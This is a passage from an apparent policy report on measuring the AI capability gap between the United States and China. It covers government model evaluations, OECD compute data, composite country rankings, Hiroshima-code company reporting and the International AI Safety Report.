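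CAISI and Epoch also differ on how much Chinese models have improved. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Epoch gave K2 Thinking 145 points and V3.1 about 138.5, a gap nearly as large as that between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Comparisons like these depend as much on which models are included as on the questions. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested how well models find flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws, and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. The test included five American models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. Each application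 had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw.

The number of held-out tests also matters. CAISI used two, PortBench and a semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 scored 74%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times V4's. On PortBench, which also tests software skills, the scores were 78% and 44%, an odds ratio of roughly 4.5 (the comparison is rough because PortBench gives partial credit). The gap might be wider on PortBench because V4 learned from public examples resembling SWE-Bench, or because PortBench requires skills V4 lacks. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

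Testers must also decide how much work a model may do before they stop it. CAISI sets its limits in weighted tokens, which are the tokens the model writes, plus 23% of the new tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. A model that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new, uses 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 415,000 weighted tokens. That is under CAISI's limit of 500,000 for a SWE-Bench task. CAISI thinks such limits are one reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

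Giving each model the same number of tokens favours models that use tokens efficiently, while giving each the same budget in dollars favours cheap models. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of UK AISI's cybersecurity exercises cost about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models but an estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4. For $85, V4 could have used about 70 times as many tokens, though they might not have improved its results. UK AISI repeated its shorter tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The token limit is therefore less likely to have determined UK AISI's result for those tasks.

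The kind of task mattered more. On short tasks that test one skill, V4 performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. On longer exercises that involve working through a whole simulated network, V4 fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best model for cybersecurity even when new. UK AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. It also says its tests didn't measure other capabilities.

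### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, the model was similar to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. UK AISI's short tasks also showed GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6. The two government laboratories agreed despite using partly different tests, although their governments are close allies.

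CAISI's estimate of China's lag behind the United States shrank by two months between April and June. Some of that gain may be real, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The overall score for GLM-5.2 drew on 15 benchmarks in four domains and no longer included abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. To separate the two effects, CAISI would have to publish V4's lag on the new set. Statisticians face the same problem when they change the basket of goods in an inflation index, and they usually publish both versions for a while.

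Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old when GLM-5.2 came out, so that claim would imply almost no lag. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics questions, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower, and ran the model on its own servers in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to offer customers. It tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is sensible for measuring the most a model can do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A Chinese laboratory could therefore repeat the GLM-5.2 tests but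 could not buy the versions of the American models that CAISI used.

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a joint assessment by the two government bodies, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), described the model as significantly below the most recent frontier models in cybersecurity. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both measures.

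In the same month, K3 was third in the world on a popular general ranking and far behind on an official cybersecurity one. The two bodies called their work preliminary and did not state the lag in months. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability has a wider margin of error than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas CAISI had scored other models on several. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark rose from 21.4% in CAISI's July report to 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is small next to the American lead, but a government that wanted to dispute the figures would ask about it.

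The cooperation may be more useful as a precedent than for the score it produced. Two governments jointly tested a model from a third country and published one agreed text about it within a week. The US and Chinese governments would find this much harder, since each would be helping to grade its own country's companies.

### A competitor as judge

Chinese readers have reason to be suspicious of CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls on China. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is legitimate to measure,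 but it is unrelated to how far behind a model is, and it makes the evaluation look more political.

Western commentators have also raised the point. The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart of V4 showed the gap widening while an independent index showed it staying roughly constant.

CAISI has two replies to the charge that it picked favourable results or crippled the Chinese models. It says it fixed its set of benchmarks before testing V4, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and two of Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2, to show that it had set the models up correctly. These are good answers, but they leave open whether the benchmarks were a fair choice. Readers also have to take CAISI's word that it fixed the set in advance. It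 could easily prove this by publishing the list before each evaluation.

CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models, which a propagandist would have left out. It reported that V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, so its conclusions on price have varied with the models tested.

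The objection to private tests is harder to answer. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's questions, although CAISI has promised a fuller description. But V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on two other tests. The gap was 16 points on PortBench, 17 on ARC-AGI-2, which the independent ARC Prize Foundation runs, and 14 on a public set of cybersecurity challenges, for which CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of the tasks. Without PortBench, V4's lag might well shrink, but it would be unlikely to disappear.

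A Chinese critic could also object that CAISI's method might give only American companies access to its private questions. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on servers it controlled, so neither company received the questions. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so the questions went to computers outside its laboratory. In principle, they could end up in an American company's later training data. There is no sign that this has happened, and CAISI could forbid it by contract, but Chinese testers would have no way to check.

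As a remedy, each country could write its own held-out test and run both countries' open-weight models on it. If the lags measured by a Chinese institute and CAISI then differed by no more than a month or two, neither would have to trust the other's questions. The comparison would omit the strongest American models because they are closed, so testing them would mean sending the Chinese questions to American companies. Both sides could reduce the risk of exposing their questions by using each set once and then publishing it, but they would have to write new questions for every round.

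## Official statistics and composite country rankings

Model tests measure the best products of a few companies, but governments are more used to official statistics about whole countries. Newspapers like composite indices, which combine dozens of weighted measures into a single score for each country. The main official source on AI is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members agree on common definitions for economic data. Its 38 mostly rich member countries include the United States but not China.

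### What the OECD counts

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website run by the OECD, catalogues national AI strategies and policies and publishes figures on AI investment, research papers and skills. The OECD also collects safety reports from AI companies. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found 118 indicators for 60 countries on the Observatory, but no overall ranking. These figures mostly describe effort rather than frontier capability.

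The newest addition is computing power. Software asks each cloud company's public interface which chips customers can rent and where, as OECD's *AI compute* explains. The companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the Swiss firm Exoscale, and China's Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD counts "availability zones", the smallest locations a customer can choose, each of which may contain several data centres. It then sorts the chips into four tiers:

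- chips that can train a model;
- chips that can only adapt a trained model or run it;
- chips that can only run one;
- chips that are no use for AI.

Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. A zone with 50,000 Nvidia H100s and a zone with eight would therefore each count as one top-tier zone. The OECD acknowledges that its data show where chips are available but not how many there are, because cloud companies don't disclose the numbers.

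Counting cloud regions (groups of zones) gives a very different comparison between countries from measuring AI supercomputer performance. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 132 cloud regions with AI chips, 26 of them in the United States. That is about a fifth of the total, whereas the United States had about three quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* says the OECD found nearly half of AI-ready regions in the United States and China together. The two countries had about 90% of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' sample.

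Public clouds are also only one of three main kinds of operator, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. The count misses government computing centres and companies that train models on their own chips. The tiers are broad enough to group Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, with the much faster B300, and the OECD's list puts one Google chip, the TPU v3, in two tiers.

China is not an OECD member, but the OECD can collect this data without Beijing's cooperation because it can query Alibaba's public interface just as it queries Amazon's. A Chinese institute could run the same queries to check the result. The OECD does not yet cover Huawei or the American companies Oracle and CoreWeave, but plans to add all three. The current chip list includes a top-tier Tencent chip but none of Huawei's Ascend chips, so it omits an important part of China's domestic supply.

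*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025) counted cloud regions, while the OECD now counts zones. A region with three zones used to count once and now counts three times, so the old totals are not comparable with the new ones. The paper also mentions a "forthcoming OECD.AI Observatory Index", so the OECD may begin ranking countries.

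### Rating AI against people

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in a beta version in 2025, rate AI systems against human abilities and do not rank countries. They cover nine abilities, from language to handling objects, and the OECD says more than 50 experts worked on them for five years. In *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, Bortolaso (2025) describes a five-level scale, running from basic to human-equivalent and beyond, but lists ten abilities rather than nine, including consciousness.

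The OECD designed the indicators for people planning education and work. A later OECD paper matched them to occupations and found that office and administrative support jobs came closest to what AI can already do, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

Someone could rate each country's best model on this scale, and Beijing might find that easier to accept than a ranking. But five levels are too few to measure a lag of several months. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, about eight months apart in CAISI's estimate, could easily get the same rating for language. The scale would be more useful for agreeing on how close AI is to some dangerous or disruptive level of skill.

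### How Stanford turns 42 measures into one score

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country, which is much broader than frontier capability. Their 2024 edition used 42 measures grouped into eight pillars.

| Pillar | Weight | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, patents, notable models |
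| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | National strategy, laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference papers on the subject |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree courses taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Social media posts and their tone |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of men and women in AI |

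The calculation has three steps. Stanford first puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the measures within each pillar, and finally a weighted average of the pillars.

In 2023, American AI companies attracted $67.2 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $7.8 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, the United States scores 100 on this measure and China about 12. The United States also produced 61 notable models to China's 15, so China scores about 25. China had nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States, so it scores 100 there and the United States about 35.

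Because these scores are relative, they cannot show how fast AI is advancing. If every country produced twice as many models next year, every score for models would stay the same.

Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The weights partly reflect data quality. The team thought education was important but gave it a weight of only 2, because the education data cover English-language courses and so favour some countries. This is statistically sensible, but it means a low weight may only reflect poor data.

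Multiplying the weights together gives 3.7 points out of 100 for being the world's top producer of notable models and 4.4 for merely having a national AI strategy. The United States and China both have a strategy, so the strategy points do not affect the gap between them, but the weighting shows how far the score is from measuring frontier capability.

Missing data can also distort the rankings. When a country has no value for a measure, Stanford uses the median for all countries. Several measures of skills and hiring come from LinkedIn, which closed its Chinese jobs app in 2023, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that differences in LinkedIn's coverage may affect the results. If China's figures were missing, the world's second AI power would be scored as a median country on those measures. Stanford also takes its supercomputer figures from the Top500 list, which relies on owners to submit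 their machines, and China has largely stopped submitting its newest ones.

### What the rankings show about the United States and China

In the 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023 and China 40.17. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and used fewer measures. The United States then scored 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. China's score fell from 57% of the American score to 47%, even though Stanford's comparison of leading models showed the gap almost closing. China may have lost ground in investment while catching up in models, but the change of measures could account for some of the fall.

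Revisions can change a country's past rank by several places. The 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy tool ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 edition ranked Britain sixth and India seventh for the same year, according to figures in Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025). Using the revised rank, the newspaper reported that India had risen four places to third. India rose one place from the rank Stanford originally published.

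The British media company Tortoise created a rival, the Global AI Index, which now also carries the name of The Observer, the newspaper Tortoise bought in 2025. The sixth edition, from that year, covers 93 countries and uses 108 measures from 24 sources, according to Taiwan News. It has three pillars:

- implementation, which covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment;
- innovation, which covers research and development;
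- investment, which covers business and government strategy.

HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index* reports that Tortoise consulted experts before weighting the measures in an earlier edition. According to SecurityInformed, Tortoise also combines a country's total AI capacity with its capacity relative to population and economy. The choice between total and relative capacity can greatly affect a country's rank. When Stanford divides its figures by population, Luxembourg comes first, Singapore second and the United States third.

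The United States is also first and China second in the Tortoise index. The Observer said that China was closing the gap at an unprecedented pace, but Stanford's scores from the same year showed the gap widening. India is third in Stanford's ranking and 17th in Tortoise's. Such disagreements are less surprising given what the indices measure. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and use from indices of governance and ethics, and puts Tortoise's in both categories. In Tortoise's 2024 edition, Saudi Arabia ranked 14th overall and first for government strategy (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy*, 2024), but 60th for talent (Middle East AI News, *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*, 2024).

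The Tortoise index has a problem as a shared indicator because it lists Taiwan among the countries, in 16th place. China stopped reporting to the UN arms register for nine years over a similar dispute. The 36 countries Stanford covers do not include Taiwan, which avoids the dispute but leaves out the place that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### The same facts, two winners

Suppose two invented countries, Arland and Borland, agree on three facts. All the numbers are also invented, and each measure is already on a scale from 0 to 100. A security ministry cares most about the strongest model, and an economics ministry cares most about whether firms use AI.

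| Measure | Arland | Borland | Security weights | Economic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's test score | 90 | 75 | 50% | 30% |
| Computing power | 80 | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| Firms' use of AI | 30 | 90 | 20% | 40% |

With the security weights, Arland scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 75, and Borland scores 70.5. With the economic weights, Arland scores 63 and Borland 73.5. Neither ministry has made a mistake. If computing power keeps its 30% weight, Borland leads once the weight on firms' use exceeds 26%, and few experts could justify choosing 25% over 27%.

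Fierce Network's opinion column *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) argued that AI creates value mainly in factories, ports and hospitals, and scored countries accordingly. China came first with 96 points, and the United States was not in the top five.

The American lead was harder to overturn in Stanford's 2023 data. The United States was ahead of China in innovation (79 points to 53) and economic competitiveness (59 to 27) and came first in policy, so no reweighting of those three broad groups would put China first. Users could still put China first by setting the tool's adjustable weights to count only papers and patents. The same formula ranked China first in 2017, at about the time that Jeffrey Ding's index put China's capability at half of America's.

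A ranking can be fairly robust about which country comes first and still be a poor basis for discussion. American and Chinese officials would do better to share the underlying table of indicators without weights, as the OECD has done so far. They could then argue openly about whether models matter more than factories.

### Slow figures and common definitions

Official statistics take time because governments have to agree on what to count and then collect it. A government that helped write a definition has less room to reject the result, but the delay makes such figures poorly suited to tracking the frontier. The capability indicators took five years to develop, longer than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. Private indices are not necessarily faster. In late November 2026, Stanford's newest scores still described 2024, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) promised an update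 by the end of the year. Scores almost two years old are of little use for measuring a gap of perhaps eight months.

When Fattorini and colleagues asked national statistical offices how many people graduated in various subjects, some sent incomplete data and others did not reply.

Statisticians could help most by measuring things that change slowly, such as chips, data centres, electricity and firms' use of AI. The OECD has called the lack of standardised measures of national computing capacity "a policy gap", and it has an expert group working on a common framework. A good start would be to define two terms. An "AI chip" could be any chip above a stated speed in a stated number format, and a "data centre" could be everything one operator runs at one site above a stated electrical capacity. Without such a rule, one analyst might count a campus of eight buildings once and another eight times,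 much as NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed for years over whom to count as a soldier.

Unlike Epoch AI, many national statistical offices can also legally require companies to answer their questions. They can publish only the total, so no rival learns how many chips any one company has. Even Chinese companies that don't disclose their clusters would have to answer their own government. The US government might doubt the Chinese total, as it doubts China's defence budget, but it could compare that figure with satellite estimates of power capacity.

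China has some access to the OECD as one of its five "key partners", but it does not vote there. The United Nations would put China and the United States on an equal footing, and two of its agencies have relevant experience. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes a composite index of its members' innovation. The *Global Innovation Index 2025* (WIPO, 2025) explains that outside experts, including the European Commission's research centre, review the method. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, collects statistics on phones and internet use from governments. A Chinese engineer, Zhao Houlin, led it until the end of 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Both countries belong to these agencies, but neither agency has a recognised measure of frontier AI.

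Washington may be the harder government to persuade. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A technical committee that defined an AI chip would be far more limited, but the Commerce Department already uses its own definition to decide which chips China may buy, and it may not want to negotiate another in talks that include Beijing.

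## Company reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Statistical offices can count chips and data centres, but the companies that build frontier models know much more about what those models can do. Since 2025 the OECD has asked AI companies the same set of questions and published the answers of those that chose to reply. The questions are about how companies manage risk, and the answers contain very little about how capable their models are, so they provide little material for a shared indicator of capability.

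### From a summit to a questionnaire

The company reports stem from an initiative of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy). In May 2023 its leaders met in Hiroshima and launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a package that included a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Its 11 voluntary actions include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitor, with the OECD's help, how companies apply the code (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

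In the summer of 2024, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the countries, which included the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. The OECD launched the finished version of the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer most of them in their own words, at any length. The questions address capability only indirectly. A company says whether it publishes documents on its models' capabilities and limits, but does not have to describe those capabilities. It explains how it protects the parameters of unreleased models, but not how many such models it has or how good they are. No question covers training compute or test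 scores.

The OECD checks that each company is based in an eligible country, answered every question and supplied working links. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does not check whether the answers are true, though companies must attest that they are. It may privately ask for supporting evidence, and it can delist a company that gives false information or acts against its own report.

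### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports nine minutes apart on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the more informative of the two. It says that OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level, or further develops one that reaches "Critical". Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers look for ways to make it misbehave. It had also worked with the American and British government testing institutes.

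OpenAI does not say in its answer about these levels which level any model had reached. Readers have to follow links to its system cards, the documents it publishes with major models, to find results. OpenAI gives only general information about its training data, to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to other Anthropic documents, mostly its Transparency Hub, in 36 of its 39 answers. This saved Anthropic from repeating material, but the company can revise its website, so the OECD's copy of the report is a poor record of what Anthropic was disclosing in April 2025.

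In one answer that bears on capability, Anthropic says it has signed an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". Companies in the forum may therefore tell each other about advances that they leave out of their public reports.

Companies also disclose some of this information in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. The August disclosure was probably more useful to a Chinese official trying to judge American frontier capability than both of the April 2025 reports.

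### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025. The total reached 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. For the second round, the OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next analysis. Its public list shows 31 reports published on 2 October and four more in November. The list does not give arrival dates, but about 31 reports probably met the deadline.

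| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 |

The list does not name Meta or xAI, although both are American frontier developers and could have taken part. Each year has one unnamed American entry, which is probably Google. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Google among the first 19 participants, and Google appears nowhere else on the list.

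No Chinese developer appears among the reports, but this is weak evidence about Chinese companies' willingness to report, since they seem to be ineligible. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation can report only if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or a country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions.

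Participation is also irregular. The OECD's rules call for a new report every 12 months, but nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed a second report by the end of November 2026. In February 2025, Amazon promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), and its report appeared at the end of October. It pledged again in May 2026, as did the French developer Mistral AI, but neither has a 2026 report on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic filed second reports more than 17 months after their first.

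### What the OECD learned from 20 reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports by Perset and Fialho Esposito. It compares the companies' answers section by section and describes common practices. Because the companies all volunteered and reported on themselves, the results can't show how AI developers behave in general.

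Many companies were developing more sophisticated ways to find risks, including AI tools that help examine a model's behaviour and deliberate attacks on their own models. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that larger companies tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with clients. This is plausible, though larger companies may also look more advanced because they have more staff to write their reports.

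According to the OECD, several participants said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit doesn't depend on outsiders reading the reports.

The reports' main weakness for readers was that they were hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and blamed this partly on the lack of structure. Bogen and colleagues, who reviewed 24 reports, found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models and one wrote mainly about its models. Some answered as developers of AI and others as users of it. Bogen and colleagues also mention an earlier interview study that proposed ranking or scoring the reports and met with objections. Companies that resist a ranking of their safety practices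 would probably also resist a ranking of their models.

### Version 2.0 and the turn to smaller firms

The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It has 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick. Respondents first say whether they develop models, build applications or put AI systems into use, and the form marks which questions suit each role. This version adds questions about AI agents.

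The tick-boxes make answers easier to compare but hide differences. Two companies can both tick "independent third-party red teaming" (attacks by outside testers) even if one hired a consultant for two days and the other gave a government institute access for months. Companies can also tick a box to say that they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they are not asked whether any of their models has crossed one.

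One new question is whether companies publish statistics on how people use their AI, by sector and country, and where readers can find them. If the large developers all published these statistics using the same definitions, readers could compare how widely different countries use these companies' products, though not how good each country's own models are.

The OECD (2026) designed the new version to attract more small and medium-sized firms. This is a sensible way to spread good habits, since most organisations that use AI didn't build the model. The 2026 respondents include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their reports may well be useful to other transport companies and schools. But the change adds very little to an indicator of frontier capability, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

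The reach of the scheme also depends on who is promoting it. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch, many of them French, and about 20 of those named had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. France went from no reports in 2025 to ten in 2026, the year it chaired the G7. Nobody proposes ranking countries by their number of reports, but a chart of participation by country could easily be mistaken for a ranking of national standing, with France first, Japan second, the United States third and China last.

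Studying what the leading developers wrote, instead of the report totals, would at most allow a comparison of declared safety practices among companies in countries close to the G7. Those practices do not indicate capability, since a country whose developers all had excellent procedures might be a year behind one whose developers had none.

### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have made similar promises elsewhere. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the *AI Safety Commitments* of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body founded in 2017 with the backing of several Chinese ministries. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to organise staff to work on safety, test models for dangers before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

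Many of these commitments overlap with the Hiroshima code, and they are just as voluntary. But the text only lists promises, so readers cannot use it to compare signatories' practices.

Those promises are only a rough guide to what the companies publish about their models. DeepSeek disclosed far more about the training of V3 than OpenAI did about GPT-4. However, DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, covered training methods and test scores but had almost nothing on dangerous uses. The version that *Nature* published that September added safety tests.

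DeepSeek has been more open than OpenAI about how it built its models, while OpenAI has been more open about its safety procedures. Information about how a model was built is more useful for measuring capability, and because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, outsiders can rerun the tests. However, Chinese developers that keep their best models closed would be harder to check.

### What a capability report could borrow

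The Hiroshima reports have several features that a capability report would need. Every respondent fills in the same form, a named organisation publishes the answers in full, and old reports stay online beside new ones. The G7 and the OECD took about 16 months to go from the code to the first reports by large companies, and their experience would help anyone designing another form.

The smallest useful addition would be a single question asking for a company's best score on an agreed public test, with the date, the model's name and the tools it used. For open-weight models, testers in either country could check the answer. For closed models, version 2.0 already has a question on whether a national AI safety institute took part in testing, and that institute could be asked to confirm the score. Some companies would leave the question blank for commercial or security reasons, but readers would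 at least see which ones did.

Annual scores would be too infrequent to track a gap of perhaps eight months. The OECD's rules allow it to request extra reports between the yearly ones, so it could ask for a new score whenever a company released a major model. It would need to enforce deadlines more strictly than it has.

Choosing a host is harder. The OECD may be neutral enough for Japanese and American companies, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a form that grew out of the G7. The group excludes China, and its Italian presidency's summary of the pilot describes the aim as AI development "based on democratic values".

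A United Nations agency could adapt the OECD's form, which is short. Companies from both countries have also signed a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories, including Zhipu, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish their approach. Version 2.0 of the OECD form cites the commitments as an example of how to set thresholds. A questionnaire based on them would be open from the start to Meta, xAI and at least one leading Chinese developer, none of which is on the OECD's list.

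## International scientific assessments of AI

A questionnaire for American and Chinese AI companies would need a host that both governments trust. Two international scientific groups are possible hosts, because experts from both countries already contribute to their reports. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which began at a British summit in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Both resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports have informed climate negotiations since 1990.

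### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments attending, including those of the United States and China, asked for a shared scientific report on the most capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the report from the start. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff at UK AISI and at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

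More than 30 people, led by the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then combined the drafts into one and sent it to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers read all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

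The government nominees give technical feedback but have no veto, and the panel as a whole does not endorse any policy. If reviewers still disagree at the end, the report can record the dissenting view under its procedures.

The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for rival governments to nominate people, since no nominee has to explain at home why she signed a call for, say, a limit on training compute. The report could still include a table of national figures under this rule, but a government that disliked its position in the table might see little difference between that and a recommendation.

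### American absence and Chinese participation

The lists of panel members show that the US government did not take part in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, though press accounts disagree on this. The British government's panel list, updated in July 2025, has 30 countries. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The panel list in the 2026 edition names only the other 29 countries. That list begins with the word "including", so it could have been incomplete, but Bengio and colleagues also count 29 nations in the abstract. Bengio confirmed at publication that the United States had declined to back the report.

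Much of the confusion probably comes from the report's claim to have nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the European Union make 32, so the claim is true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries. The American absence was also recent, since an update from the same team in November 2025 still described a panel of 30 countries.

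Many Americans worked on the 2026 edition anyway. Its writers include researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its company reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

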